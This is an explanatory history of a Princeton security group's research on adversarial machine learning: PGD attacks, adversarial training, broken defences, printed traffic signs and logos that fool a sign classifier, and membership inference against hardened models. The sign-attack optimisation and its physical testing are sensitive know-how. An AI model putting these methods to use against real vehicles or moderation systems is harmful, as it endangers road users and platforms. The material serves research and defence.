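# Adversarial machine learning at Princeton's security group before language models, and its carryover to jailbreaks

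## The group, its field and the rule of testing against an informed attacker

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. Research began in the early 2000s, mostly on simple classifiers such as spam filters. It grew quickly after 2013, when teams led by Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy showed that neural networks that label images accurately can mislabel them after changes a person would hardly notice. Prateek Mittal's group at Princeton University entered the field around 2017. For about six years it mainly attacked and defended image classifiers, and in 2023 some of its members turned to language models.

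Those were the kind of models behind chatbots. Developers first train such a model to predict text, then to be helpful and refuse harmful requests. The result is called an aligned language model. ("Alignment" can also mean getting an AI system to pursue what people intend, and refusal is a small part of that.) A jailbreak is an input that gets an aligned model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. The group's first jailbreak paper, in 2023, used altered images to do this.

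### A security group in an engineering department

Mittal came to machine learning from network security. He earned his doctorate at the University of Illinois under Nikita Borisov and then worked at Berkeley under Dawn Song, according to the Blavatnik Awards' *Prateek Mittal*. He joined Princeton in 2013 and is a professor of electrical and computer engineering there. His best-known result concerns the certificates used to verify a website's identity. Before issuing one, a certificate authority checks that the applicant controls the site. An attacker who can divert internet traffic near the authority can pass that check for a site they do not own. Mittal and his collaborators had authorities repeat the check from several points on the internet. Princeton University's *Prateek Mittal wins ACM Grace Hopper Award* (2024) reports over 2.5 billion certificates issued this way, for 350 million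 websites.

The group's work on machine learning covered three kinds of attack, which Princeton University's *Protecting smart machines from smart attacks* describes for a general audience. Poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from. Evasion alters the inputs to a trained model. Privacy attacks extract information about the people whose data was used in training. Mittal told Nathans in *How artificial intelligence can be turned against us*, a Princeton podcast, that content moderation was a natural target, since platforms use learned models to enforce rules and people will try to get banned material past them. A chatbot's refusals somewhat resemble such a filter, though any security researcher might have made Mittal's point.

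Ten of Mittal's students and colleagues recur in the work from 2017 on:

- Arjun Nitin Bhagoji, an early doctoral student, worked on evasion and on poisoning models that many phones train jointly.
- Chawin Sitawarin co-wrote the early image papers before leaving for graduate study at Berkeley.
- Liwei Song, a doctoral student, studied what trained models leak about their training data.
- Vikash Sehwag, also a doctoral student, worked on inputs unlike anything in the training set, and later on synthetic training images.
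- Chong Xiang built defences against adversarial patches, small image regions that an attacker controls completely.
- Saeed Mahloujifar, a postdoctoral researcher, worked with Xiang on patches and with Sehwag on synthetic images.
- Xiangyu Qi and Tinghao Xie began with poisoned training data and moved on to the safety of language models.
- Tong Wu and Ashwinee Panda shared first authorship, with Jiachen Wang, of a 2024 paper on privacy in language models.

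### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. A computer represents an image as a row of numbers, with one number per pixel for a grey image and three for a colour image. MNIST, a standard test set of handwritten digits, has grey images of 28 by 28 pixels, so each input is 784 numbers and the label is a digit from 0 to 9. CIFAR-10 is harder and has small colour photographs of ten kinds of object.

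A neural network computes its answer using a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. It produces a score, called a logit, for each possible label. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the label with the highest probability is the output. The loss is a number that measures how wrong this output is. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label, so it is near zero when that probability is close to 1 and large when it is close to 0.

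The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number that goes into the calculation, showing how steeply the loss rises or falls when that number increases a little. During training, the network is shown an image, the slopes for the weights are computed, and every weight is moved slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This is repeated many thousands of times. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed, compute the slopes for the pixels, and move the pixels in the direction that raises the loss.

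### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose to make a model give a wrong or forbidden output. A model's resistance to such inputs can be judged only under a threat model, which limits what the attacker may do. Without limits, an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide a threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and argue that a claim of robustness without one is either impossible to refute or trivially false.

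The attacker's goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). Most of the literature limits the attacker's capabilities with a perturbation budget, ε, that caps the distance between the original image and the altered one. Three measures of distance are common. L0 counts the pixels that changed. L2 is the straight-line distance between the images, treating each as a point in a space with one dimension per color value. L∞ is the largest change to any single color value, so the attacker may change every pixel, but only slightly. A common L∞ budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 8 of the 256 brightness levels.

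Real attackers need not respect any such cap. A sticker on a road sign, for example, changes a few pixels a great deal. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this but defend small budgets as a useful exercise, because a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks, even though one that resists them may still fail.

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker doesn't have the weights and may only be able to send inputs and read the outputs. Adversarial examples often transfer between models, which narrows the gap between the two. A black-box attacker can train a substitute model, attack it, and find that many of the resulting examples also fool the original.

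### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The simplest gradient attack takes one step, shifting every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the field's standard tool. For an L∞ budget the update is

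xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y) ) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, y is the true label, θ the weights, L the loss and ∇ₓ the gradient with respect to the pixels. The attack uses only the gradient's sign at each pixel and moves the pixel by the step size α in that direction. The projection Π then moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit. In practice the attack often starts from a random point within this limit and runs several times.

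This climb is not guaranteed to find the worst possible image, because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the peaks it reached were far apart but almost equally high. From this they conjectured that a network that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone. The conjecture is based on experiments and does not rule out a rare, much higher peak that gradient methods miss.

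Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues instead solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where δ is a change to the image and S the set of changes within the budget. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and PGD solves it approximately. The outer minimum is training as usual, on the altered images with their correct labels. Their best CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 46%, meaning that it still labelled 46% of test images correctly under the strongest attacks they tried. On MNIST the figure was above 89%. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network labels about 95% of clean images correctly and practically none under a comparable attack, so 46% was a large gain. The method needs a larger network, and training against one kind of change gives only limited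 protection against others.

### How the field came to demand adaptive attacks

One successful attack is enough to break a defence, so the defender has to show that no attack within the threat model succeeds. A few defences come with a mathematical proof of this. The rest depend on tests, which were weak for years because researchers ran existing attacks against their new defence and reported that the attacks failed. An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence and targets its particular weak points.

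Defensive distillation was an early example of a defense that stopped known attacks but failed against attackers who adapted to it. It trains one network on the task, then uses that network's output probabilities as labels to train a second, which is the one deployed. Its inventors found that this cut the success rate of known attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, traced the apparent gain to the second network's very large logits, which made a standard attack stall. They scaled the logits down, made two other small changes, and got the label they wanted on 96.4% of MNIST images. Weeks later, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced three stronger attacks, each using a different measure of distance, and all three succeeded every time.

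Other researchers had meanwhile tried to detect adversarial examples and reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods and defeated them all. They wrote a new loss that is low only when an image both fools the classifier and passes the detector, then minimised it. Some of the detectors did badly even against an attacker who did not know about them. One that had caught 99% of images from simple attacks caught 81% from a stronger general-purpose attack, and raised false alarms on 28% of normal images. The best of the ten, which relied on random changes inside the network, forced the attacker to alter CIFAR-10 images about five times as much, but the alterations remained invisible. Later that year Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, broke all three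 defences they tested, with success rates of 99% or higher. MagNet's designers had assumed that the attacker would not know its parameters, so Carlini and Wagner trained their own copies of it and attacked those.

The next study, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), explained why so many defences had looked good. It examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that adversarial examples still existed but the gradients no longer led to them. Some defences inserted a step with no usable gradient, others added randomness, and others chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. The paper described a remedy for each cause. For example, an attacker can run a step with no usable gradient unchanged but substitute a smooth approximation when computing the gradient,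 or can average the gradient over many random draws. With such methods, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

One of the broken defences recoded each pixel as a string of ones and zeros and added adversarial training, for a reported robust accuracy of 80%. The new attack reduced this to 30%, lower than adversarial training achieved alone. The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients were Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a weaker variant of it. That result was a major reason adversarial training became the baseline for later work.

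Athalye and colleagues also listed symptoms that anyone can check for, such as a black-box attack beating a white-box one or an attack with an unlimited budget failing. The next year, Carlini and colleagues published guidelines that made adaptive attacks the core of any evaluation. They tied the rule to Kerckhoffs' principle, an 1883 axiom of cryptography that a system should stay secure when the enemy knows everything about it except an easily replaced key.

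*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that nearly every new defence came with an adaptive evaluation by 2020, up from almost none in 2017 and a third in 2018. Tramèr and colleagues tested thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them without new techniques. The original evaluations had often reused an attack built for an earlier defence without rethinking it for the new one. The thirteen were chosen to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not estimate how often defences fail in general, and "circumvented" means a substantial drop in accuracy, not always a drop to zero. Still, the result showed that a paper could include an adaptive evaluation without properly testing its defence against an informed attacker. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no automatic procedure can replace an attack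 designed by hand for the specific defence.

### Where Princeton stood

The rule of testing against an informed attacker came mostly from outside Princeton. Researchers at Berkeley, MIT, Google, Stanford and Tübingen wrote these papers. One of the ten detection methods that Carlini and Wagner defeated in 2017 was from Princeton.

 

That method was a defence by Bhagoji, Daniel Cullina and Mittal, which *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2017) describes in full. It uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which a data set varies most, then trains the classifier on only the top few dozen. The reasoning is that a classifier has to put large weights on low-variance directions to get any use out of them, and an attacker exploits large weights. Discarding those directions should therefore hinder the attacker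 much more than it harms the classifier.

Bhagoji and colleagues tested their defence of discarding directions against an informed attacker. They computed gradients through the whole system, including the discarding step, and wrote that a sound defence should not depend on "security through obscurity". Keeping 40 of MNIST's 784 directions cut the success rate of Carlini and Wagner's attack at an L2 distance of 1.0 from about 65% to 29.5%, and lowered ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point.

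When Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the defence, they too found that it helped. Fooling the best version took nearly three times as much alteration as fooling the same network with all 784 directions. Bhagoji and colleagues had tested the defence against an adaptive attack, but their baseline was weak because it was a simple, fully connected network. A convolutional network, the usual design for images, was more accurate and harder to fool even without a defence, and adding the Princeton method to one brought no improvement. Bhagoji and colleagues likewise reported only a marginal gain on a convolutional network.

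So the group was already testing against informed attackers in 2017, a year before the study of obfuscated gradients, but it did not invent the practice. Bhagoji and colleagues cite the defeat of defensive distillation as an example of what happens to defences tested only against known attacks. Mittal, like Wagner and others in the field, also had a background in security, where Kerckhoffs' principle is common knowledge.

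## Traffic signs that fool a classifier, 2018

In early 2018 the group tested adversarial examples on physical traffic signs. In *DARTS*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) printed signs that a classifier mistook for other signs, and drove a car past them to see whether the errors persisted with a moving camera. *Rogue Signs* (2018), a shorter account by the same five authors, appeared at a security workshop that May.

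Sitawarin and colleagues used only targeted attacks, most of them white-box. They defended the white-box assumption by pointing out that an attacker could buy or rent the same model of car, feed images to its classifier and train a close copy.

### The sign reader

The group attacked a two-stage system that it had built itself. To look for circles, the detector blurs a video frame to remove noise, marks the edges, and applies a circle Hough transform, which counts each edge pixel toward every circle it could lie on. The system then crops a square around each circle and shrinks the square to 32 by 32 pixels.

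A convolutional network labels the result. The group trained it on a German collection of about 52,000 images showing 43 kinds of traffic sign, and it labelled 98.5% of the validation images correctly. The network has to choose one of the 43 labels even if the square contains a hubcap or a shop logo, so the system discards any label with low confidence.

### Making a sign that survives the camera

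A standard attack adjusts the pixels of one fixed image, but a camera in a moving car never captures exactly that image. The sign appears larger, darker or at a slant, and shrinking the image blurs it. On 1,000 small test images, Carlini and Wagner's attack produced the chosen label 97.9% of the time, but only 46.7% of the time after random changes to brightness, perspective and size.

Anish Athalye and three colleagues introduced the remedy, expectation over transformations, in 2017. The attacker optimises the average result over many randomly transformed copies of the image, so that the pattern can't depend on one view. Using this method, Sitawarin and colleagues reached 99.1% on the same kind of test images, and 95.5% after the random changes. A group led by Ivan Evtimov was using the same idea on stop signs at about the same time.

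Their procedure starts from a single high-resolution picture:

1. Choose the picture and the target label T.
2. Make a mask that separates the sign from its background, by finding the sign's outline and filling it in.
3. Shrink picture and mask to 32 by 32 pixels.
4. Search for a change δ that makes the network output T under random transformations.
5. Enlarge δ to the size of the original picture, add it, and print the result.

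Step 4 solves

min over δ of c · (1/B) · Σᵢ F( τᵢ( x + M · δ ) ) + max( ‖δ‖ₚ , L )

where

F(z) = max( highest logit of any label other than T − logit of T , −K )

- x is the shrunken picture. M is the mask, with 1 for each pixel on the sign and 0 for each pixel of background, so the attacker wastes no effort on the background.
- τ₁ to τ_B are the random transformations, 128 of them by default. Each one tilts the picture by moving its four corners, adds the same brightness to every pixel, and resizes it. Gradients can pass back through all three operations to the sign.
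- F is positive while some other label beats T and negative once T leads. The floor −K stops the search from gaining anything more once T leads by K. A larger K gives a more confident wrong answer.
- ‖δ‖ₚ is the size of the change. The main experiments used L1, the sum of the changes to all the color values regardless of sign.
- L is a fixed number here, not the loss. While the change is smaller than L, making it smaller still brings no benefit. This matters because printing and filming can wipe out a very faint pattern.
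- c weighs fooling the network against keeping the change inconspicuous.

The search takes up to 3,000 steps, or about a minute per sign on the group's hardware. When Sitawarin and colleagues left out all variation in perspective and brightness, the classifier gave the target label to only 6.3% of the simulated views of altered signs, compared with 36.7% under their usual settings. Most of that difference came from the random tilts, since leaving out the brightness changes alone lowered the figure only to 34.6%. Stronger tilts raised the figure to 44.9% but required a more visible pattern.

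### Altered signs, logos and blank discs

The simplest version of the attack starts from a real traffic sign and changes it slightly so that the network classifies it as a different one. Most earlier work had done the same. Sitawarin and colleagues call this an in-distribution attack because the starting image resembles the training data.

The group's own contribution was the out-of-distribution attack, which starts from something that isn't a traffic sign. Streets have many round objects that the detector will pick up, and the attacker can use any of them. In one version, the logo attack, the optimisation alters a familiar logo as little as possible. In the other, the custom sign attack, it starts from a plain coloured disc and fills in a shape such as a star, a heart or the words "Hello, World!". This second attack limits the position of the pattern but not its strength, as with the adversarial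 patches that the group began defending against in 2020.

An unaltered logo does little harm because the network labels it with low confidence and the label changes as the car moves. In one example in Sitawarin and colleagues' workshop paper, the network classified an ordinary logo as "bicycles crossing" with a confidence of 0.59, which the system would reject. After the attack, it classified the logo as a stop sign with a confidence of 1.0. The network can label a plain disc with very high confidence, but the label depends on the light and the angle, so an attacker can't choose it.

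In digital tests, the attack produced the target label for 85.7% of 140 altered logos and 54.3% of the altered high-resolution traffic signs. One possible reason for the difference is that a real sign already contains strong evidence for its own label, which the attack has to overcome.

### Lenticular prints

*DARTS* also describes an attack that needs no optimisation. It uses lenticular printing, the technique behind postcards whose picture changes when tilted. Strips of two images alternate under a sheet of narrow lenses, and each lens shows a strip of one image or the other depending on the viewing angle. If the driver's eyes and the car's camera are at different heights, the driver could see a harmless sign while the camera records a dangerous one. Sitawarin and colleagues made such prints with an ordinary printer, free software and a lens sheet anyone can buy.

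In this case, the classifier correctly labels the image the camera captures, so training it to resist adversarial examples does not help.

In a small test, the group stuck three prints on an indoor surface and photographed them with a phone from 1.9 metres, at heights of 1.5, 0.8 and 0.5 metres. The system classified them as the expected sign each time. With the lenses they used, the driver's and camera's lines of sight have to differ by 12.5 to 25 degrees. That is easy to arrange at 1.9 metres, but at 10 metres, with the sign at the driver's eye level, the camera would have to be about 2.2 metres above or below the driver's eyes, which no ordinary car allows. The test shows that the optical effect works, but it is weak evidence of a threat on the road.

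### The drive-by test

For the road test, Sitawarin and colleagues chose two examples each of altered signs, logos and custom signs that had done well in simulation. They printed them as posters 30 inches square and fixed them to a pole two metres above the ground. A camera behind the windscreen filmed as the car approached from about 25 metres away at about 16 km/h. The system examined every fifth frame, or six a second, so one approach gave at most about 34 readings.

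The success rate is the number of frames in which the system read the target sign, divided by the number in which it detected any sign at the poster's location, so frames in which the detector missed the poster don't count. The figures for the main classifier are averages over two signs and three runs. The group also ran the same videos through a second network that the attack had not used, as a black-box test.

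| Attack | Main classifier | Second classifier, best sign only |
|---|---|---|
| Altered signs | 92.8% | 96.7% |
| Logos | 52.5% | 32.7% |
| Custom signs | 96.5% | 97.7% |

The paper's introduction gives success rates "in excess of 90%" for both in-distribution and out-of-distribution attacks. Custom signs reached that rate, but logos worked in about half the frames. Logos are the more worrying kind of out-of-distribution attack, since a passer-by would expect to see one. Sitawarin and colleagues suspected that one of their logos had a difficult target. The altered signs may have had an easy target, because the attack only had to turn one speed limit into another.

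The black-box column looks better than the white-box one in two rows because it reports only the better sign of each pair. An attacker without access to the second network would not know which sign that was. Both networks had also learned from the same training images. Far fewer attacks transferred over the full set of digital examples: 7.1% for altered signs, 14.3% for logos and 3.3% for custom signs. So the road test shows that a carefully chosen print can fool this system consistently, but not that most such prints will.

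Princeton University's group put its attack code, the weights of its networks and some of the adversarial signs online.

### Attacking a hardened classifier

Sitawarin and colleagues then tested whether adversarial training would stop the attacks. In digital tests on the adversarially trained network, attacks using altered signs succeeded 2.5% of the time, those using logos 11.4% and those using custom signs 6.7%. They concluded that out-of-distribution attacks are a new way around this defence.

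Altered logos had also fooled the ordinary network more often than altered signs, so part of the gap existed before the defence. Adversarial training cut the success rate of altered signs about twentyfold and that of logos seven- to eightfold, which still suggests that it protects less well on images unlike the training data. The starting image also matters a great deal, even among real signs. When the group altered the small, low-resolution images of its standard test set instead of high-resolution pictures, 36.4% of the attacks succeeded against the hardened network, more than for logos. That test involved no mask and no resizing, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

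The training was also weak. The group's own attack was far too slow to run inside a training loop, so they trained on examples from a one-step attack. A network can learn to resist that single step and still be fooled by an attack that takes thousands of smaller ones, as theirs was. Logos might therefore have succeeded more because the defence was poor than because logos are especially effective. Sitawarin and colleagues did try Mądry and colleagues' stronger, many-step training. It failed to converge on their enlarged training set, a known problem with small networks. It did converge on the original set, but the resulting network resisted altered signs less well than the one-step version.

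*Better the Devil you Know* (Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up, filled this gap by testing an attack on a large CIFAR-10 network that had been through the many-step training. Starting from CIFAR-10 images, the attack made the network choose a randomly selected target class 22.9% of the time. With the same budget, it succeeded 44.9% of the time from ImageNet photographs, which show other kinds of object, and 87.9% of the time from random noise.

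Adversarial training covers only the training images and a small region around each one. Test images of the same kind fall near those regions, so the protection carries over to them. The training doesn't control what the network does with an image far from all of those regions, but the network must still give it one of the ten labels. A mathematical proof of robustness has the same limit if it covers only the regions around known images. Sehwag and colleagues attacked an MNIST network trained for provable robustness and succeeded 0.6% of the time when they started from digits and 72.1% of the time when they started from ImageNet photographs.

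Starting from images outside CIFAR-10 does not always help. Handwritten digits were a worse starting point than CIFAR-10's own images, at 5.1%. When the attack had to reach the label the network considered least likely, noise succeeded only 7.1% of the time, against 5.1% for CIFAR-10 images. This may be because noise lies close to just a few of the labels.

The obvious countermeasure is to reject unfamiliar inputs, as the sign reader does with its confidence threshold. Sehwag and colleagues tested two more elaborate detectors of unfamiliar images. Both look for low confidence, so the high confidence that lets an attack fool the classifier also gets it past them. One detector missed 81.6% of attacks that started from internet photographs. A better remedy was to add an eleventh label, "background", and include 5,000 ImageNet pictures and attacks on them in the adversarial training. The success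 rate of attacks that started from ImageNet pictures fell from 44.9% to 7.4%, and some of the protection extended to other image collections.

In the same paper, Sehwag and colleagues applied the method to Clarifai, a commercial content moderation service. *DARTS* had suggested that out-of-distribution attacks might be of limited interest for such services. They made the service label 30 harmless images, including handwritten digits and noise, as explicit, gory, suggestive or drug-related, as they chose. They had no access to the model and estimated its gradients from about 3,000 queries per attack. They were concerned that such attacks could keep human moderators busy with many false alarms.

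### Do such signs fool real cars?

Researchers were already arguing about this before *DARTS* came out. In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues printed altered stop signs and photographed them from two distances for *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. They tested the signs on YOLO, a network that finds and labels objects in a scene. When the signs were altered with one many-step attack, YOLO detected them 45% as often as clean signs from half a metre and 96% as often from a metre and a half. The researchers inferred that a car would misread such a sign only within a narrow range of distances. But their attacks did not account for distance, so the experiment couldn't show what an attacker who planned for it might do.

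Evtimov's group accounted for distance and angle, and its stop signs with posters and stickers fooled a classifier in drive-by tests. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (October 2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on that group's videos and found that both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. They argued that a classifier given neat 32-by-32-pixel crops is a poor stand-in for a detector. A close crop removes most of the effect of distance and angle, whereas a detector draws its boxes imprecisely, works with more pixels and takes in the surroundings.

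Much of this applies to *DARTS* as well. Evtimov's group cropped the signs by hand. Sitawarin and colleagues automated this step, so their attack had to cope with imprecise crops. But their detector accepts anything round, so the attack never had to fool it, and the network behind it still received images of only 32 by 32 pixels.

Later papers contradicted the stronger suggestion that detectors might be immune. In December 2017, three of the same four authors, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, though they needed large changes to the sign. *ShapeShifter* (2018) also fooled Faster R-CNN, with patterns that a person would probably notice. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) describes stickers that hide a stop sign from a detector and others that make it detect a stop sign where there is none.

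Another objection is that attackers don't need such methods. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that an attacker can put a bag over a stop sign or knock it down, and that a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway. This argument is persuasive for attacks that hide signs, but less so for logos that a car reads as signs, because a passer-by would notice a bag or a fallen pole but could easily miss a slightly odd logo.

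The first test on a production car was based directly on the Princeton work. Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at Harman, a company with an automotive security business, reported it in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019). They drew new random transformations at every step of the optimisation, modelled changes of light more realistically, and kept the patterns grey to look like dirt or wear. Since they could not see inside the car's system, they showed about 1,500 altered speed-limit signs on a television screen to a camera and a different classifier. About 100 passed, and they printed a selection of these.

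On a test track, about 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and did so on almost every lap. This count includes signs that made the system freeze for about a minute. The signs had already passed heavy screening, so the success rate for a typical altered sign would be much lower, but an attacker who can do the screening needs only one reliable sign.

Later tests on more cars found that such attacks usually failed. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) reproduced three published attacks that hide a sign, building each against two different detectors. They tested them on every stop-sign and speed-limit function of four popular car models from 2023 and 2024, running each of the 30 combinations three times. Two combinations succeeded in every run, both against the same car's stop-sign function, and the other 28 always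 failed. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for attacks on models the attackers had no access to.

Wang and colleagues traced part of the difference to memory. Three of the four cars, once they had seen a sign for a single second, remembered it until they had driven past its position, even if the sign had been out of sight for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment of the approach. To make a false sign appear, it has to work only once. If an attack succeeds with probability f at each of m separate moments, the chances are

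hiding: fᵐ    false sign: 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

With f at 50% and five moments, hiding a sign succeeds 3% of the time and showing a false one succeeds 97% of the time. These figures are rough because successive moments are not independent. Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack, and the car that two attacks fooled had it.

If real systems work this way, the logo attack is more dangerous than its 52.5% suggests, because a car might need to misread the logo only briefly. The effect of altered signs is harder to judge because it would depend on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one in the car's memory, a question Wang and colleagues left for future work. They tested only hidden signs on the cars, and Morgulis and colleagues tested only altered speed-limit signs, so neither study tested logos or custom signs on a production system.

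The closest test of that kind needed no optimisation. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes an attack on the Mobileye 630 PRO, a commercial driver-assistance camera, using a printed lottery advertisement whose winning numbers already looked like speed-limit signs. The researchers changed one number from 35 to 30 because the camera recognises 30 km/h signs but not 35 km/h signs. The camera then identified the number as a real sign.

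## Privacy leaks in models hardened against attack, 2019 to 2021

Adversarial training gave the traffic-sign classifier partial protection, but the following year the group measured a side effect of the method. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, found that image classifiers hardened against adversarial examples usually reveal more about their training data than ordinary classifiers do. Reza Shokri, of the National University of Singapore, had led the team that introduced the kind of attack they used to measure the leak.

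### Membership inference

Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in a model's training set. The attacker already has the record and wants to learn only whether it was used for training, which can be sensitive. For example, if a hospital trained a model on its patients' data, anyone whose record is in the training set must have been a patient there.

The attack is possible because training lowers the loss on the training records in particular, so a network tends to be more confident about them than about new ones. In a simple version, the attacker guesses "member" when the network gives the record's true label a probability above some threshold. To choose the threshold, an attacker can train shadow models, which imitate the target but are trained on data the attacker has picked, and find the threshold that best separates their training records from other records.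 Song and colleagues instead used the threshold that worked best on the target itself, so their figures assume an attacker slightly better informed than is likely in practice.

In their tests a record was equally likely to come from inside or outside the training set, so a coin flip would be right half the time. The attacker's advantage rescales accuracy so that a coin flip scores zero and a perfect attack scores 1:

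advantage = 2 × (accuracy − ½) = (share of members called "member") − (share of non-members called "member")

Mądry and colleagues released a robust CIFAR-10 network that labels 99% of its training images and 87% of test images correctly, and an ordinary one that labels 100% and 95% correctly. An attacker can guess that an image was in the training set (a "member") whenever the network labels it correctly. Against the robust network, this attack identifies 99% of members but also wrongly flags 87% of non-members, an advantage of 12 percentage points (56% accuracy). Against the ordinary network, the advantage is 5 points.

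A model's confidence reveals much more than its predicted label does. Using a confidence threshold, Song and colleagues reached a membership inference accuracy of 57.4% (an advantage of 15%) on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 74.9% (an advantage of 50%) on an adversarially trained one.

### Why hardening increases the leak

Adversarial training fits the network to a small region around each training image, which Song and colleagues liken to adding many virtual training images. The network has to fit its training data much more closely, and it generalizes poorly to new images. Their robust network kept the right label under attack for 96% of training images but only 47% of test images. An attacker who guessed that an image was in the training set whenever the network kept the right label under attack would therefore have an advantage of about 49%, four times the advantage from checking the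 labels of unaltered images.

To check this explanation, they removed ten training images at a time, retrained the network, and measured how much its confidence on those images changed. Across the 60 images tested, the robust network depended more on each image than the ordinary network did.

The leak also grew with the amount of hardening. Membership inference was 67.2% accurate when training applied the attack to half of the training images, and 75.7% accurate when it applied the attack to all of them. Raising the perturbation budget from 2 to 4 to 8 brightness levels out of 255 raised the accuracy from 66.5% to 72.4% to 75.7%. Larger networks leaked more as well, because they had the capacity to fit the whole region of allowed perturbations around each training image. A network too small to do this leaked less, but it was also less robust, even on its own training images.

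### Attacks built for hardened models

Song and colleagues designed two new attacks that exploit the gap between a network's performance on training and test images under attack. In one, the attacker runs PGD on the record, within the budget used in training, and applies the threshold to the network's confidence on the altered version. The network usually keeps most of its confidence on a training image but often loses it on a new one. The attacker needs only a rough idea of the budget. On the face data described below, budgets of 9 or 10 brightness levels worked slightly better than the true budget of 8.

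The other attack works on models trained for provable robustness. Such training comes with a procedure that computes a lower limit on the network's confidence in the true label under any change to the input within the budget. The attacker runs this procedure on the record and compares that limit with the threshold.

A more elaborate version of the PGD attack pushes each image toward every wrong label in turn and feeds all the results to a small neural network trained to recognise members. It was the most accurate method on each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, with accuracy ranging from 69% to 91% depending on the class.

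### Six defences and one exception

The study covered six ways of hardening a network. Three train on adversarial examples:

- PGD adversarial training is Mądry and colleagues' method.
- Distributional adversarial training penalises large changes instead of capping them.
- Difference-based adversarial training penalises any difference between the network's outputs on an image and on its altered copy.

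The other three methods compute an upper limit on the loss an attacker can cause within the budget and train the network to lower it. Duality-based verification finds this limit by solving a simplified version of the attacker's problem. Abstract interpretation and interval bound propagation both pass the range of allowed pixel values through the network, layer by layer.

The Yale Face data set has 2,414 greyscale photographs of 38 people under varied lighting, and Fashion-MNIST has 70,000 small greyscale images of clothes and shoes. The table gives the accuracy of the best membership attack in each case, excluding the attack that uses a small neural network. None of the three provable methods could handle the large CIFAR-10 network.

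| Training method | Yale Face | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.9% | 57.1% | 57.4% |
| PGD adversarial training | 68.8% | 64.5% | 75.7% |
| Distributional adversarial training | 64.1% | 59.5% | 67.2% |
| Difference-based adversarial training | 65.6% | 58.8% | 67.1% |
| Duality-based verification | 64.5% | 50.6% | – |
| Abstract interpretation | 67.1% | 50.8% | – |
| Interval bound propagation | 76.1% | 52.7% | – |

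The attacker's largest advantage against a hardened network was 4.5 times the advantage against the ordinary network on Yale Face, 2 times on Fashion-MNIST and 3.5 times on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training also doubled the advantage on phone-sensor recordings of people walking, sitting and doing other activities.

Song and colleagues concluded that all six methods increase the risk, but in their Fashion-MNIST results all three provable methods leaked less than ordinary training. They attributed this to the networks fitting the data poorly, with accuracies of only 75% to 90% on their own training images. To test this explanation, they applied duality-based verification to a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training set, which was small enough for the network to fit. Membership inference accuracy rose from 71.5% for ordinary training to 78.5% at a budget of 0.75 brightness levels, then fell to 72.7% at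 1.5 levels, where the network again struggled to fit the data. Hardening therefore seems to cause more leakage when it succeeds on the training data but fails to carry over to new data.

If that is right, the conflict between robustness and privacy need not be permanent, though Song and colleagues left the question open. On Yale Face, adding a penalty that helps robustness carry over to new images raised robust accuracy from 78% to 89% and cut the attack's accuracy from 68.8% to 63.1%. The attack's advantage over random guessing was still more than twice its advantage against the ordinary network. On Fashion-MNIST, the same penalty almost eliminated the leak but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about four percentage points.

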